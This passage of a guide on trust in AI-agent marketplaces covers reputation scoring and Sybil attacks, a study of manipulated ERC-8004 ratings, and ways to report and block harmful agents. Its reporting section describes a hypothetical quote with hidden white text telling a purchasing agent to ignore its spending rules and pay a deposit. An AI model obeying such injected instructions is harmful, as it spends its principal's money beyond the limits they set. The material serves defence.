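The owner would probably also choose the pre-trusted members. Kamvar and colleagues call these members essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because even one dishonest pre-trusted member would undermine the results.

New members start with a score of zero in EigenTrust, so they might never get a chance to prove themselves. In the simulations, users therefore picked a member with zero trust 10% of the time. That risk is reasonable for a free file, but the factory may not want to send every tenth deposit to an unknown supplier.

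### Why fake identities still work

EigenTrust doesn't stop Eastgate from raising its own score. Suppose Eastgate creates a fake agent that has never sold a filter, and the two give all their trust to each other. The factory and Northfield report the same trust as before, but the final scores are now 0.31 for Eastgate, 0.27 for the factory, 0.25 for the fake and 0.17 for Northfield. Eastgate has moved from last place to first.

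In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many agents. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur) shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Suppose the hub asks each applicant to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. A firm with 100 laptops can then pass as 100 applicants, and a single laptop can do the same in 100 hours if applicants don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time.

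The other approach is to accept that there will be fakes and compute scores so that the fakes are useless. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that this is impossible for a large class of methods. As Traupman restates the result, any system with symmetric reputation is open to Sybil attacks. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of reports, so swapping the agents' names would swap their scores. An attacker can exploit this by building a fake copy of the entire network, with one fake agent for every real one and the same reports between them. Both halves then get the same scores, so the best fake agent scores as high as the best real one. According to Loiseau, no symmetric method protects the ranking even if the attacker can add only one fake.

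Starting from an agent that the asker already trusts can avoid this problem. The copy then looks different from the original, because only the original contains the starting agent. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric methods resist Sybils. Asymmetry alone isn't enough, though, because Eastgate beat EigenTrust even when a pre-trusted factory made it asymmetric.

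**Maximum flow** is an asymmetric method that limits what fake identities can gain. It treats each endorsement as a pipe with a limited capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the asker. Suppose the honest members extend a total of 10 units of trust to an attacker, who creates 1,000 fake identities that endorse each other with a million units each. The fakes together still receive at most 10 units, because all their trust has to come through the pipes from the honest members.

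If the hub scores each of the 1,000 identities separately, every one could get a score of 10. When they all vote on a supplier, the hub should therefore calculate the flow of trust to all voters at once, so that the 1,000 identities' votes count for at most 10 in total.

Maximum flow stops an agent from manipulating its score but not its rank. Suppose Eastgate receives 10 units and Northfield receives 15, of which 10 come through Eastgate. Eastgate can overtake Northfield by withdrawing its endorsement, which cuts Northfield to 5. PathRank avoids this by ranking agents according to the shortest chain of trust from the starting agent. If Eastgate is a link in Northfield's shortest chain, it is already closer to the start than Northfield and gains no rank by breaking the chain. Loiseau lists PathRank as resistant to fakes in both score and rank. However, PathRank ignores the evidence from additional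 chains, so ten good chains to a supplier count no more than the best one.

These methods assume that an attacker can easily create fake identities but will struggle to get honest members to trust them. Yu, in *Distributed Computing Column 43*, describes this as the intuition behind Sybil defences based on social networks, where the attacker has to get real people to befriend invented ones. The assumption may be weaker for agents. If a purchasing agent automatically endorses every supplier after one successful 10-dollar order, an attacker can get each fake supplier endorsed for the cost of filling one order.

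*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares the field to cryptography before it had rigorous proofs. Many systems are safe only because their owners keep the formula secret, avoid high stakes or use outside information to detect cheating. The paper proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions, so the impossibility result for symmetric methods doesn't rule out strong protection.

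### What the defences cost honest newcomers

In practice, a hub will combine a formula with rules that make cheating more expensive. All of these rules also burden newcomers.

| Defence | How an attacker can get round it | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pay it, if one fraud earns more | Money that a small firm may not have |
| Deposit | Cheat many buyers before the hub reacts | Money tied up for as long as it trades |
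| Verified operator | Set up shell companies | Paperwork and loss of anonymity |
| Reports only for proven transactions | Trade with himself | No score until the first sale |
| Separate score for each task | Build a record in the right task | A fresh start in every new line of business |
| Decay over time | Wait until bad reports fade | A good record that fades in quiet months |
| Endorsement graph | Win one careless endorsement | The need for an introduction |

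Friedman and Resnick show that entry fees fail when some players are much richer than others. If a fee hurts a wealthy player only a hundredth as much as a poor one, a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats will keep poor players out. In many cases, the best available fee excludes some honest players and still doesn't deter the richest cheats.

A deposit is fairer because honest agents get it back, but somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits it. On a hub, the owner decides, which gives the owner power over members' money. The deposit also has to match the possible gain from fraud. A supplier with a 500-dollar deposit at the hub could collect 1,400 dollars in advance from each of ten buyers and disappear with 14,000. The hub could prevent this by not letting a supplier hold more in advance payments than its deposit, but then a small workshop couldn't accept the factory's order.

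**One identity per operator.** Verifying operators' identities can stop whitewashing without making their names public. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which rely on blind signatures, a technique for signing something without seeing it. An operator creates a new key pair, disguises the public key, and sends it to an intermediary with proof of the operator's real identity. The intermediary checks that this operator has never had such an identifier on the hub and signs the disguised key. The operator then removes the disguise and has a valid certificate that even the intermediary can't link to the operator. An operator that cheats can't get a second identifier on that hub.

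In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues or fees. An operator should wait a random time before using the certificate, or the intermediary could guess the link from the timing. The scheme also needs a reliable way to tell whether two applicants are the same. This is harder for companies than for people because one person can own several companies.

**Proven transactions.** The hub can require a payment receipt with each report. Northfield's 100 invented customers would then need 100 payments, but Northfield can pay itself. If the hub charges a 2% fee, 100 fake sales of one dollar each cost only two dollars in fees. Weighting reports by the value of the deal makes this more expensive. To fake 100 sales of 1,000 dollars each, Northfield would pay 2,000 dollars in fees, more than the 1,400 dollars it could steal from the factory in one deposit. But weighting by value also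 favours large suppliers, and the hub or somebody it trusts has to see who paid whom.

**Scores per task.** An agent with 200 good reports for translations and none for filters has an overall beta score of 0.995, but its filter score should be 0.50. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single overall score lets agents carry a reputation into fields where they haven't earned it. Their MG-EigenTrust computes reputation across several topics. They tested it in simulations against groups that behave well in one topic to hide collusion in another, but they haven't yet calibrated the thresholds for punishing an agent. Splitting the record also leaves fewer reports behind each score, so it takes fewer false reports to change one.

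**Decay.** Suppose reports lose half their weight every 90 days. After 180 days without new business, Northfield's 18 good and 2 bad reports count as 4.5 and 0.5, and its score falls from 0.86 to 0.79. A supplier with 2 good and 18 bad reports can raise its score from 0.14 to 0.35 by waiting 360 days. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) combines decay over time with decay by connectivity, which discounts agents that are weakly connected to the rest of the network. A cluster of fake agents is often connected by a single link, but so is an honest newcomer with one customer. Both kinds of decay therefore lower the scores of honest participants too.

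**Endorsement graphs.** ERC-8107 is a specification for a public trust registry on the blockchain Ethereum. Agents go by names from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), such as alice.agents.eth, and can endorse one another with "marginal" or "full" trust. Anyone who organises a joint task chooses a gatekeeper whose judgement counts. If the factory chose its trade association, the check would run like this:

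1. The association has endorsed a wholesaler, and the wholesaler has endorsed a new filter supplier.
2. The supplier's side submits this chain of names.
3. The software checks that every endorsement in the chain reaches the minimum level that the factory has set.
4. It also checks that the association hasn't issued a denial against anyone in the chain.

A denial is stronger than a withdrawn endorsement. If the association only withdraws its endorsement, the wholesaler can still get in through another member's endorsement, whereas a denial makes every chain that passes through the wholesaler fail.

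This design starts from a chosen observer, as the theory recommends, so a thousand fakes that endorse only each other can't pass. But the check only tests whether a chain of endorsements exists, and doesn't limit how many agents can get in through one endorsement. If the wholesaler carelessly endorses one fake, that fake can endorse the other 999, and all of them pass. If somebody notices, the association can then shut them all out by denying the first.

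The registry also ties trust to an ENS name regardless of who controls it, so if the wholesaler sells its name, the buyer inherits every endorsement. The specification recommends that endorsements for high-stakes purposes expire within 90 days and that organisers watch for changes of control. If an honest member lets its name lapse and then registers it again, organisers who follow these recommendations will ignore its old endorsements until its partners renew them.

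### When the model changes overnight

The beta score assumes that the chance of a good deal stays the same. This is roughly true of a human business, whose staff and habits change slowly. But Northfield can replace its agent's model in an evening, and every earlier report then describes a different system. Zhang and colleagues point out that EigenTrust and similar methods assume fairly stable identities and don't deal directly with replaced code.

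Suppose the new model gets half of its orders wrong. After 20 more deals, 10 good and 10 bad, Northfield's score drops from 0.86 to 0.69, still far above its true success rate of 0.50. A longer good record hides a decline for longer, since a supplier with 180 good and 20 bad reports would fall only from 0.90 to 0.86 after the same 20 deals.

The hub could delete the record whenever the software changes, but honest operators would then have to start over as newcomers after every update and might put off security fixes. As a compromise, the hub could keep part of the old record. If a fifth of Northfield's reports carried over, the new version would start at 0.77 and fall to 0.56 after the same 20 deals. This only works if the hub knows about the change, which requires either an honest operator or proof of which software is running, such as BAID's. An operator that rents its model may not know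 that the model company has altered it. One such update could also make hundreds of suppliers' records out of date on the same day.

Part of the record stays useful after a model change. Friedman and Resnick treat reputation mainly as a motive for good behaviour, not as a measure of skill, and a new model affects the two differently. It can change how accurately Northfield's agent reads an order, but refunding a botched order is still up to the company, which wants to sell filters next year. It would therefore make sense for a hub to keep one record of the operator's honesty, which remains valid after an update, and another of the current version's competence, most of which has to be rebuilt.

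A company loses its motive to protect its reputation when it plans to close. Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that players don't know in advance when they will leave, but they note that players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. A supplier that plans to close in a month can use its ten-year record of honesty to collect deposits for orders it won't fill. A hub that holds deposits can reduce the temptation by keeping them until the last orders have arrived and the buyers have had time to complain.

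## What happened when an open registry published reputation scores?

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite. Its software has run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, almost anyone can rate it, and everyone can read the ratings. Researchers can therefore check how far known weaknesses of reputation scores, such as Sybil attacks, appear in practice.

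### How ERC-8004 works

The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can sell or give away. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, such as that of its A2A Agent Card. In the reputation registry, a reviewer rates an agent with a number and can add two tags that name what the number measures, such as "uptime". The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat a job with its own money at stake, or rely on an attestation from a hardware enclave.

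Suppose Northfield registers its sales agent and the factory rates a delivery. The blockchain stores the agent's number and link, the factory's rating and tags, and whether the factory has withdrawn the rating. The registration file is usually too long to store there cheaply, so it can be stored on an ordinary web server. The factory can also publish a file elsewhere that explains its rating and includes proof of payment. A withdrawn rating stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating, so Northfield could show that it has paid a refund.

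The registry's only rule about who may rate an agent bars its owner and authorised operators. The software checks this only by comparing account addresses, so Northfield's owner can open a new account, called a wallet, and praise the agent from there. The ratings are also attached to the agent's number, so anyone who buys the agent's token gets its record as well.

An earlier draft from Ethereum required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and every score to be between 0 and 100. The version in use has neither requirement. Advance authorisation would have let a bad supplier shut out unhappy customers, and according to the draft it would only partly have reduced spam, because an attacker can authorise his own fake reviewers. The fixed scale, however, would have prevented some of the problems that followed.

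### Most registered agents are placeholders

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. The data include 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
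| Agents without a link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

The paper's abstract describes the service addresses as "live", but the 3%, 4% and 15% figures are based on declared addresses, so some of the services may not work. The researchers may also have excluded some working agents with badly formatted files, because they accepted a file as valid only if its type label matched the standard exactly.

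Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of that chain's total. One template, which describes a trading agent with "on-chain reputation", accounts for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. The top 1% of wallets own more than half of the agents on Ethereum and Base.

An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may have good reasons to reserve an identity before its agent is ready, so a placeholder isn't necessarily a fraud. But a buyer can't tell from the number of registrations how many agents it could hire.

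### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The researchers set four conditions for a trustworthy score: its ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest ratings can't move it at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. The plain average of an agent's ratings failed all four.

This test is harsh because ERC-8004 warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, with help from services that rate the reviewers. But Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet, and any that appear will have to start from the same raw data.

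The ratings use incompatible scales. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of them recorded an agent's revenue. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" range from 3 to 100 with a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. If one customer gives Northfield 5 out of 5 and another gives it 60 out of 100, the average of the raw numbers is 32.5.

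A single rating can also move the average as far as an attacker likes. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that moves the average to a target τ is

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

Suppose Northfield has nine ratings that average 80 and wants to raise its average to 95. One more rating of 230 would do this (10 × 95 − 9 × 80), and the registry would accept it because its only limit on the size of a rating is a number with 38 zeros. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0.

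Capping ratings at 100 would make this only slightly harder. Northfield would then need 27 ratings of 100 to reach 95, and it could send them all from one wallet. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Few ratings included evidence of a real interaction. Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of them had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some customers may have left out this evidence, so the researchers also looked for payments over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request with digital dollars. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made an x402 payment to anyone. They could still have used a free service or paid in another way, but the registry gave customers no way to reach about 41% of the rated agents on Base, because those agents had no link to a registration file.

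Finally, a rating costs only the network's transaction fee. The median fee was 0.055 dollars on Ethereum, 0.0042 on BSC and 0.0027 on Base, where Northfield's 27 ratings would cost about seven cents. A single top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average past 90. The researchers compared this cost with the x402 payments traceable to individual agents on Base. The median agent with at least one such payment had received 0.70 dollars, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was 16.74 dollars. Actual revenues are higher, since many payments go to shared wallets or through escrow services. The comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but it does not show that buyers have lost much money to it.

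The study found almost no correlation (0.05) between the BSC and Base scores of the 159 agents rated on both chains. If the scores measured an agent's quality, an agent that does well on one chain should usually do well on the other.

### Who wrote the ratings

A new wallet needs some cryptocurrency to pay fees, and the blockchain shows where that cryptocurrency came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back to its source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. If wallet A first funded wallet B, and B first funded C, then B and C both trace back to A and belong to the same group. The researchers then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated the scores.

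| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other affected scores | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares of agents left with no ratings: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. By both sets of figures, most scores on BSC and Base came entirely from flagged reviewers. About 45 wallets wrote almost all the ratings on BSC.

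A shared funding source is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets. Fifty customers withdrawing money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can look just like one person funding fifty wallets. The researchers ignored funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets. The test can also miss a careful attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

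The study gives no error rate for the flags, and its robustness checks cover only how it sorted agents by their descriptions. The limitations it lists are that it covers only three chains and leaves out the validation registry, which nobody had yet launched on those chains. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore rough estimates of coordination.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence that some ratings did not come from independent customers. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through the same smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. About 73% of their scores were exactly 70.

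But coordinated ratings aren't always dishonest. A company that tests thousands of agents from several of its own wallets would be flagged too, even if it reported every result correctly. On BSC, the flagged ratings mostly lowered the scores that could be recalculated, whereas bought praise would be expected to raise them. The pattern on Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service address, but only 9% of those with no file link. In the first group, flagged ratings raised the scores of agents that also had unflagged ratings by a median of 15.9 points.

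On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that came with proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs mean little, because reviewers can enter whatever they like. However, 669 of these ratings cite a payment number that matches a real transaction, and in all but one case the money went to the same escrow service. The reviewers may have paid agents they controlled themselves, or copied the numbers from other people's payments. The funding test may also have flagged some real customers.

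### Proposed repairs and the response

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide placeholders. They also want each tag to have a fixed unit and range, with one agreed tag for an overall rating. These changes would fix the incompatible scales and place little burden on honest users.

The study's recommendations against manipulation are harder to put into practice. It suggests replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. This works well if most ratings are honest, but if over 90% come from coordinated groups, as the flags suggest for BSC and Base, the median will mostly reflect those groups' ratings.

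The researchers would also require a confirmed payment or task behind every rating, although a supplier can still pay itself through a second wallet. They also propose that reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. The registry would then need someone to judge disputes. A proposed limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder would have stopped the group of 20 on BSC from dominating the ratings. But it could also make thousands of customers who funded their wallets from one exchange share a single reviewer's influence. The researchers want agents to carry their scores from one chain to another only after such repairs, since manipulated scores would otherwise spread too.

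The researchers reported their main findings to the proposers of ERC-8004 and revised the paper after receiving feedback, which they don't describe. The earlier draft says the proposers' general approach is to publish ratings in a common format and let others build reputation services on top. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. A buyer who relies on that score avoids the worst problems with raw averages but has to trust Helixa's judgement.

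Registrations have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, though this count may include more than the three chains in the study. The October revision of the study still uses data up to 13 May, so it can't show whether the newer ratings are any better. It also still reports no validation registry on the main networks.

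### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

The AgentValve protocol has agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, measured in money, instead of trying to calculate a trustworthy score for everyone. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The protocol thus limits spending with the maximum-flow method, which limits how much trust can reach a group of fakes.

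Suppose the factory trusts a wholesaler with $3,000, and the wholesaler trusts Northfield with $2,000. The factory wants to pay Northfield a $1,400 deposit.

1. A program outside the blockchain searches for a route and finds the one through the wholesaler.
2. A smart contract checks that both links have 1,400 dollars of trust available. In a single step, it pays Northfield and reserves that amount on both links.
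3. Until the factory reports on the deal, other buyers who rely on the wholesaler have only 600 dollars of trust available for payments to Northfield.
4. If the factory reports a good result, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth 1,400 dollars from the factory to Northfield. A neutral report only frees the trust. A bad report permanently removes 1,400 dollars of trust from both links.
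5. If the factory misses the deadline, anyone can ask the contract to close the deal as neutral.

Northfield gets the money at once, and a bad report doesn't bring it back. AgentValve limits the total loss. If honest agents have extended 2,000 dollars of trust to Eastgate and its fakes, those agents can have at most 2,000 dollars at risk with the group at any time, whether Eastgate has created ten fakes or 10,000.

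The first links come from a few agents called TrustRoots. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of trust from a TrustRoot, up to a set budget. A fraudster who pays 50 dollars can therefore use that trust to steal at most 50 dollars. Sellers can earn more trust through successful sales. A new buyer can make its first payment to a seller that a TrustRoot already trusts. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted members, and the guarantees assume that all of them are honest.

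A dishonest buyer could try to damage the network by buying from honest sellers and filing false complaints, which destroy the trust along the route. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for this as well:

destroyed trust ≤ (H − 1) × money paid to honest agents

H is the largest number of links allowed in a route. If H is 4, an attacker who has paid honest sellers 1,000 dollars can destroy at most 3,000 dollars of trust between honest agents. The attack may cost less than that payment, because the attacker keeps whatever he bought. A smaller H would reduce the possible damage but leave some honest buyers without a route to the seller they want.

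The researchers tested a prototype on a local copy of Ethereum's software, using made-up workloads and a network based on real Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Attacks designed to destroy as much trust as possible reached the calculated maximum, so the formula doesn't overestimate the danger. These tests support the proofs, but past payments only roughly approximate decisions about whom to trust.

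Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices at the time. The contract stores only a hash of the list of reserved amounts, which made approval up to 40.8% cheaper than storing the full list, but whoever closes the deal has to supply the list again. The fee hardly matters for a $1,400 deposit, but it would make a one-cent request uneconomical. It would probably be lower on Base, where a rating under ERC-8004 costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum.

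The limit on losses depends on buyers reporting fraud before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is one week, but Eastgate's filters start to fail only after six weeks. Each week, the contract would close the previous week's deals as neutral and free the same 2,000 dollars of trust, which Eastgate could use to defraud new buyers. Eastgate could collect 12,000 dollars before the first filter failed. A longer deadline would prevent this but would also tie up trust that honest suppliers need for their next orders.

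A patient fraudster can still build up a record on small orders, although forty 10-dollar orders earn only 400 dollars of new trust to exploit. The protocol counts the price of those orders, regardless of what they cost to fill. A seller of filters has to buy or make 400 dollars' worth of goods to earn that trust, while an agent that sells automatically written market reports could earn it for almost nothing.

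## How can a harmful agent be reported and blocked, and a wrong block undone?

Suppose Harlow Air, another imaginary supplier, sends the factory's purchasing agent a quote through the hub. The quote looks normal but contains a hidden instruction, in white letters, to ignore the agent's spending rules and pay a 1,900-dollar deposit into a new account. The agent tries to pay, but the gateway refuses because the agent has already spent 300 dollars this month and the payment would exceed the 2,000-dollar limit. The factory has lost nothing, but Harlow's agent may be sending the same quote to every other buyer on the hub.

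Such attacks already happen in public. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute analysis for Australia's industry department, cites a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It sorts agent networks by who has the power to act. A company can stop any agent it runs itself. In a shared environment with agreed rules, somebody can enforce those rules against every member. On the open internet, nobody has that authority. A hub is a shared environment with agreed rules, so a report to it can lead to action.

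### What a useful report contains

"Harlow's agent is malicious" gives the hub nothing to check. A report is more useful if it includes:

- the agent's identifier, its operator and, if known, which running copy sent the message
- the exact message, with its hidden text and formatting
- the messages before and after it
- what the receiving agent did next, such as the attempted payment
- a person at the reporting company who can answer questions

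The exact message matters because the white line disappears when an agent summarises the quote. The receiver's software should therefore save the original before the model reads it. Evidence on a website can also change. Reid and colleagues mention a flaw in Moltbook that let people edit any existing post without logging in, so an investigator might have found harmless text where an agent had read an attack.

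The report also contains the attack, so if the hub uses a language model to sort reports, that model reads the line of white text too. Reid and colleagues suggest passing untrusted data through a quarantined agent that has no permission to act, and a hub could do the same with reports.

A receiver's account of its own actions is harder to check. *PCM* (short for "proof-carrying messages", 2026) partly solves this by sending an agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent can't control. The agent's messages then carry the log records that support each claim. The factory's report, for example, could include the payment gateway's record of the refusal. But a result supplied by the agent's own process is still only the agent's claim.

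The purchasing agent can file a report within a second, which may protect the next buyer. But if the hidden line had worked, the agent might have noticed nothing, or might have been tricked into reporting an innocent competitor. The operator therefore also needs a way to file reports, for example when an accountant finds a strange payment the next morning. Third parties need one too. If a fraudster copies Northfield's Agent Card, Northfield is a victim even though it never received any of his messages. It can't prove what he wrote to others, but it can send the hub the false card.

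### Message franking

If the hub can read messages, it can check the factory's report against its own log. With end-to-end encryption it can't, and Harlow could claim that the factory invented the white line. Message franking lets a receiver prove to the hub what an encrypted message contained, while the hub learns nothing about unreported messages.

Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes the design that introduced it. The design uses HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key and the text can recompute the value, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or find a second text that fits. On a hub, it would work as follows:

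1. Harlow's agent generates a random number N and adds it to the message. Together they form M. The agent then computes a commitment to the text, called the franking tag:

   T = HMAC(N, M)

2. The agent encrypts M and sends it to the hub along with T. The hub can read T but not M.
3. The hub stamps the commitment with its own secret key K. The context consists of the sender, the receiver and the time:

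   R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context)

4. The hub forwards the encrypted message with T and R. The purchasing agent's software decrypts it, finds N inside and recomputes T. If the result doesn't match, it throws the message away unread.
5. To report the message, the factory sends the hub M, N, R and the context. The hub recomputes T from M and N, and then checks R with its key.

The random number keeps the text secret. Without it, the hub could compute the tag for likely messages, such as "We accept your offer", and see which one matched. Because the context in the stamp names the sender, a fraudster can't send an abusive message from one of his accounts to another and present it as Northfield's.

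The receiver keeps the stamp, so the hub doesn't have to store anything for each message. But operators have to make sure that a helper agent that runs for three minutes hands them its messages and stamps before it stops, or nobody can report the messages later.

Step 4 is stricter for agents than for people. On Facebook, the receiving app checks the tag before it displays the message. An agent's software has to check the tag before the model sees any of the text. Otherwise, an attacker could send a message with an injected instruction and a false tag, and leave no usable evidence.

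### What the stamp proves, and to whom

A valid stamp proves to the hub that Harlow's account sent this text to the factory at this time. It doesn't prove that Harlow's managers knew about the white line or that the text is true, and a thief could have been using Harlow's key.

The stamp also proves nothing to outsiders, because anyone who holds K could have made it. A court or another hub therefore has to trust the hub's word. Facebook wanted this property, which it calls third-party deniability, so that nobody could publish a private message with mathematical proof of who wrote it. However, senders give up deniability towards the moderator, according to the survey *SoK* (2023).

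Deniability is less attractive in business. If Northfield confirms an order, the factory wants evidence it can show a judge, and an ordinary signature provides that. A hub could require signatures on orders and payments and use franking for the rest of the conversation.

Reporting a message doesn't weaken the encryption of other messages. *Outside Looking In* (2022) explains that reporting doesn't break the promise of a private conversation, because a participant chooses to reveal the message. The stamp can also protect the reporter by showing that the reporter received the illegal material and didn't create it.

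### From Facebook's design to hidden senders

*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) credits Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart with formally defining the encryption that franking needs. Researchers now require both *receiver binding*, which prevents a receiver from accusing a sender of a message the sender never wrote, and *sender binding*, which prevents a sender from getting a message accepted that the receiver can't report.

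Facebook's first system lacked the second guarantee for attachments. It encrypted pictures and videos with AES-GCM, which is fast but doesn't tie an encrypted file to a single set of contents, so a dishonest sender can prepare one file that opens as two different pictures under two keys. Dodis and colleagues used this weakness to send an objectionable image that the recipient couldn't report. The same problem could affect a hub where agents exchange catalogues and contracts as attachments, so the commitment has to cover the contents of every file.

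Facebook's method also requires the platform to know who sent each message. Some messaging services hide this, and adding "from Harlow" to the encrypted text doesn't help, because anyone can write Harlow's name. Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Message Franking*, replace the platform's stamp with a special signature. If A is the sender, B the receiver and J the moderator, it uses three operations:

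- A computes σ = Sign(A's private key, B's public key, J's public key, message).
- B runs Verify with B's own private key to check that the moderator will accept σ.
- J runs Judge with J's private key to confirm that A wrote the message.

Outsiders can't tell a real signature from a forgery, so a sender can still deny to them having written a message. The moderator can also be a separate organisation from the one that delivers the messages. In a trial, Tyagi and colleagues sent signed messages through Twitter and had an independent service judge the reports. Each signature was under 500 bytes, and each operation took less than 10 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model call takes. Issa, Alhaddad and Varia later presented a faster version in *Hecate*.

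### Reports that leave out the context

A genuine message can still mislead when it is reported out of context. Suppose the factory's agent had written to Harlow, "Please send us an example of a hidden instruction so that we can test our filter." Suppose Harlow's agent had complied, and the factory had reported only the reply. Ordinary franking would confirm that the reply was genuine but would not show that the factory had asked for it.

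*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) closes this gap by having the platform keep separate counts of the messages each of the two parties sends and receives. Each time a message is sent or received, the platform stamps the commitment together with the current counts.

Suppose Harlow's reply is its fourth message, and the stamp records that Harlow had received five messages from the factory by then. If the report contains none of those five, the hub's reviewer can see they are missing and ask for them. Both sides receive the stamps, so Harlow can submit the request itself.

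The counters show whether an agent had received a question before it sent an apparent reply. Timestamps wouldn't be enough, because an agent may send a message one second after the question was sent but before the question arrives. The hub has to store only four numbers per conversation, but it must observe when each message is sent and when it is received.

### No known use in agent networks

No agent network appears to use message franking yet, although some encrypt messages end to end. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* specifies encrypted messaging between agents through a relay service. Abba Baba, which runs a marketplace for agents, reports in *The Heartbeat of Agentic Economy Report* (2026) that its servers pass on messages they can't read.

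Abba Baba has the sender sign a hash of the encrypted message, which proves who sent it. But the marketplace encrypts with AES-GCM, the method that caused trouble for Facebook's attachments. A moderator would also need proof of which key was correct in a dispute about a carefully prepared message. Franking takes little computation and has been public for ten years, so the cryptography is probably not what is missing. A hub also needs people and rules to handle reports.

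### Six responses, from mild to severe

Suppose the hub has confirmed that Harlow's agent sent the white line. Harlow could still be a fraudster or a victim. The possible responses differ in how much they stop and how hard they are to undo.

| Response | Who decides | Effect on Harlow |
|---|---|---|
| Block by one receiver | The factory | It can't write to the factory |
| Rate limit | The hub's software | It can contact only a few new buyers an hour |
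| Quarantine | The hub's software, then a person | The hub holds its messages back |
| Suspension | The hub's staff | Its agent can't use the hub |
| Revocation across hubs | Credential issuers and other hubs | Its agent loses access elsewhere too |
| Action against the operator | The hub, an arbitrator or a court | All its agents lose access, or the company pays damages |

The factory can block Harlow without proof, since nobody has to do business with Harlow. The hub needs better reasons, because a block there affects Harlow's dealings with everyone else.

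How much evidence it needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent is malicious, L the loss that a block would prevent if it is, and C the cost to Harlow if it isn't. A block does more good than harm on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

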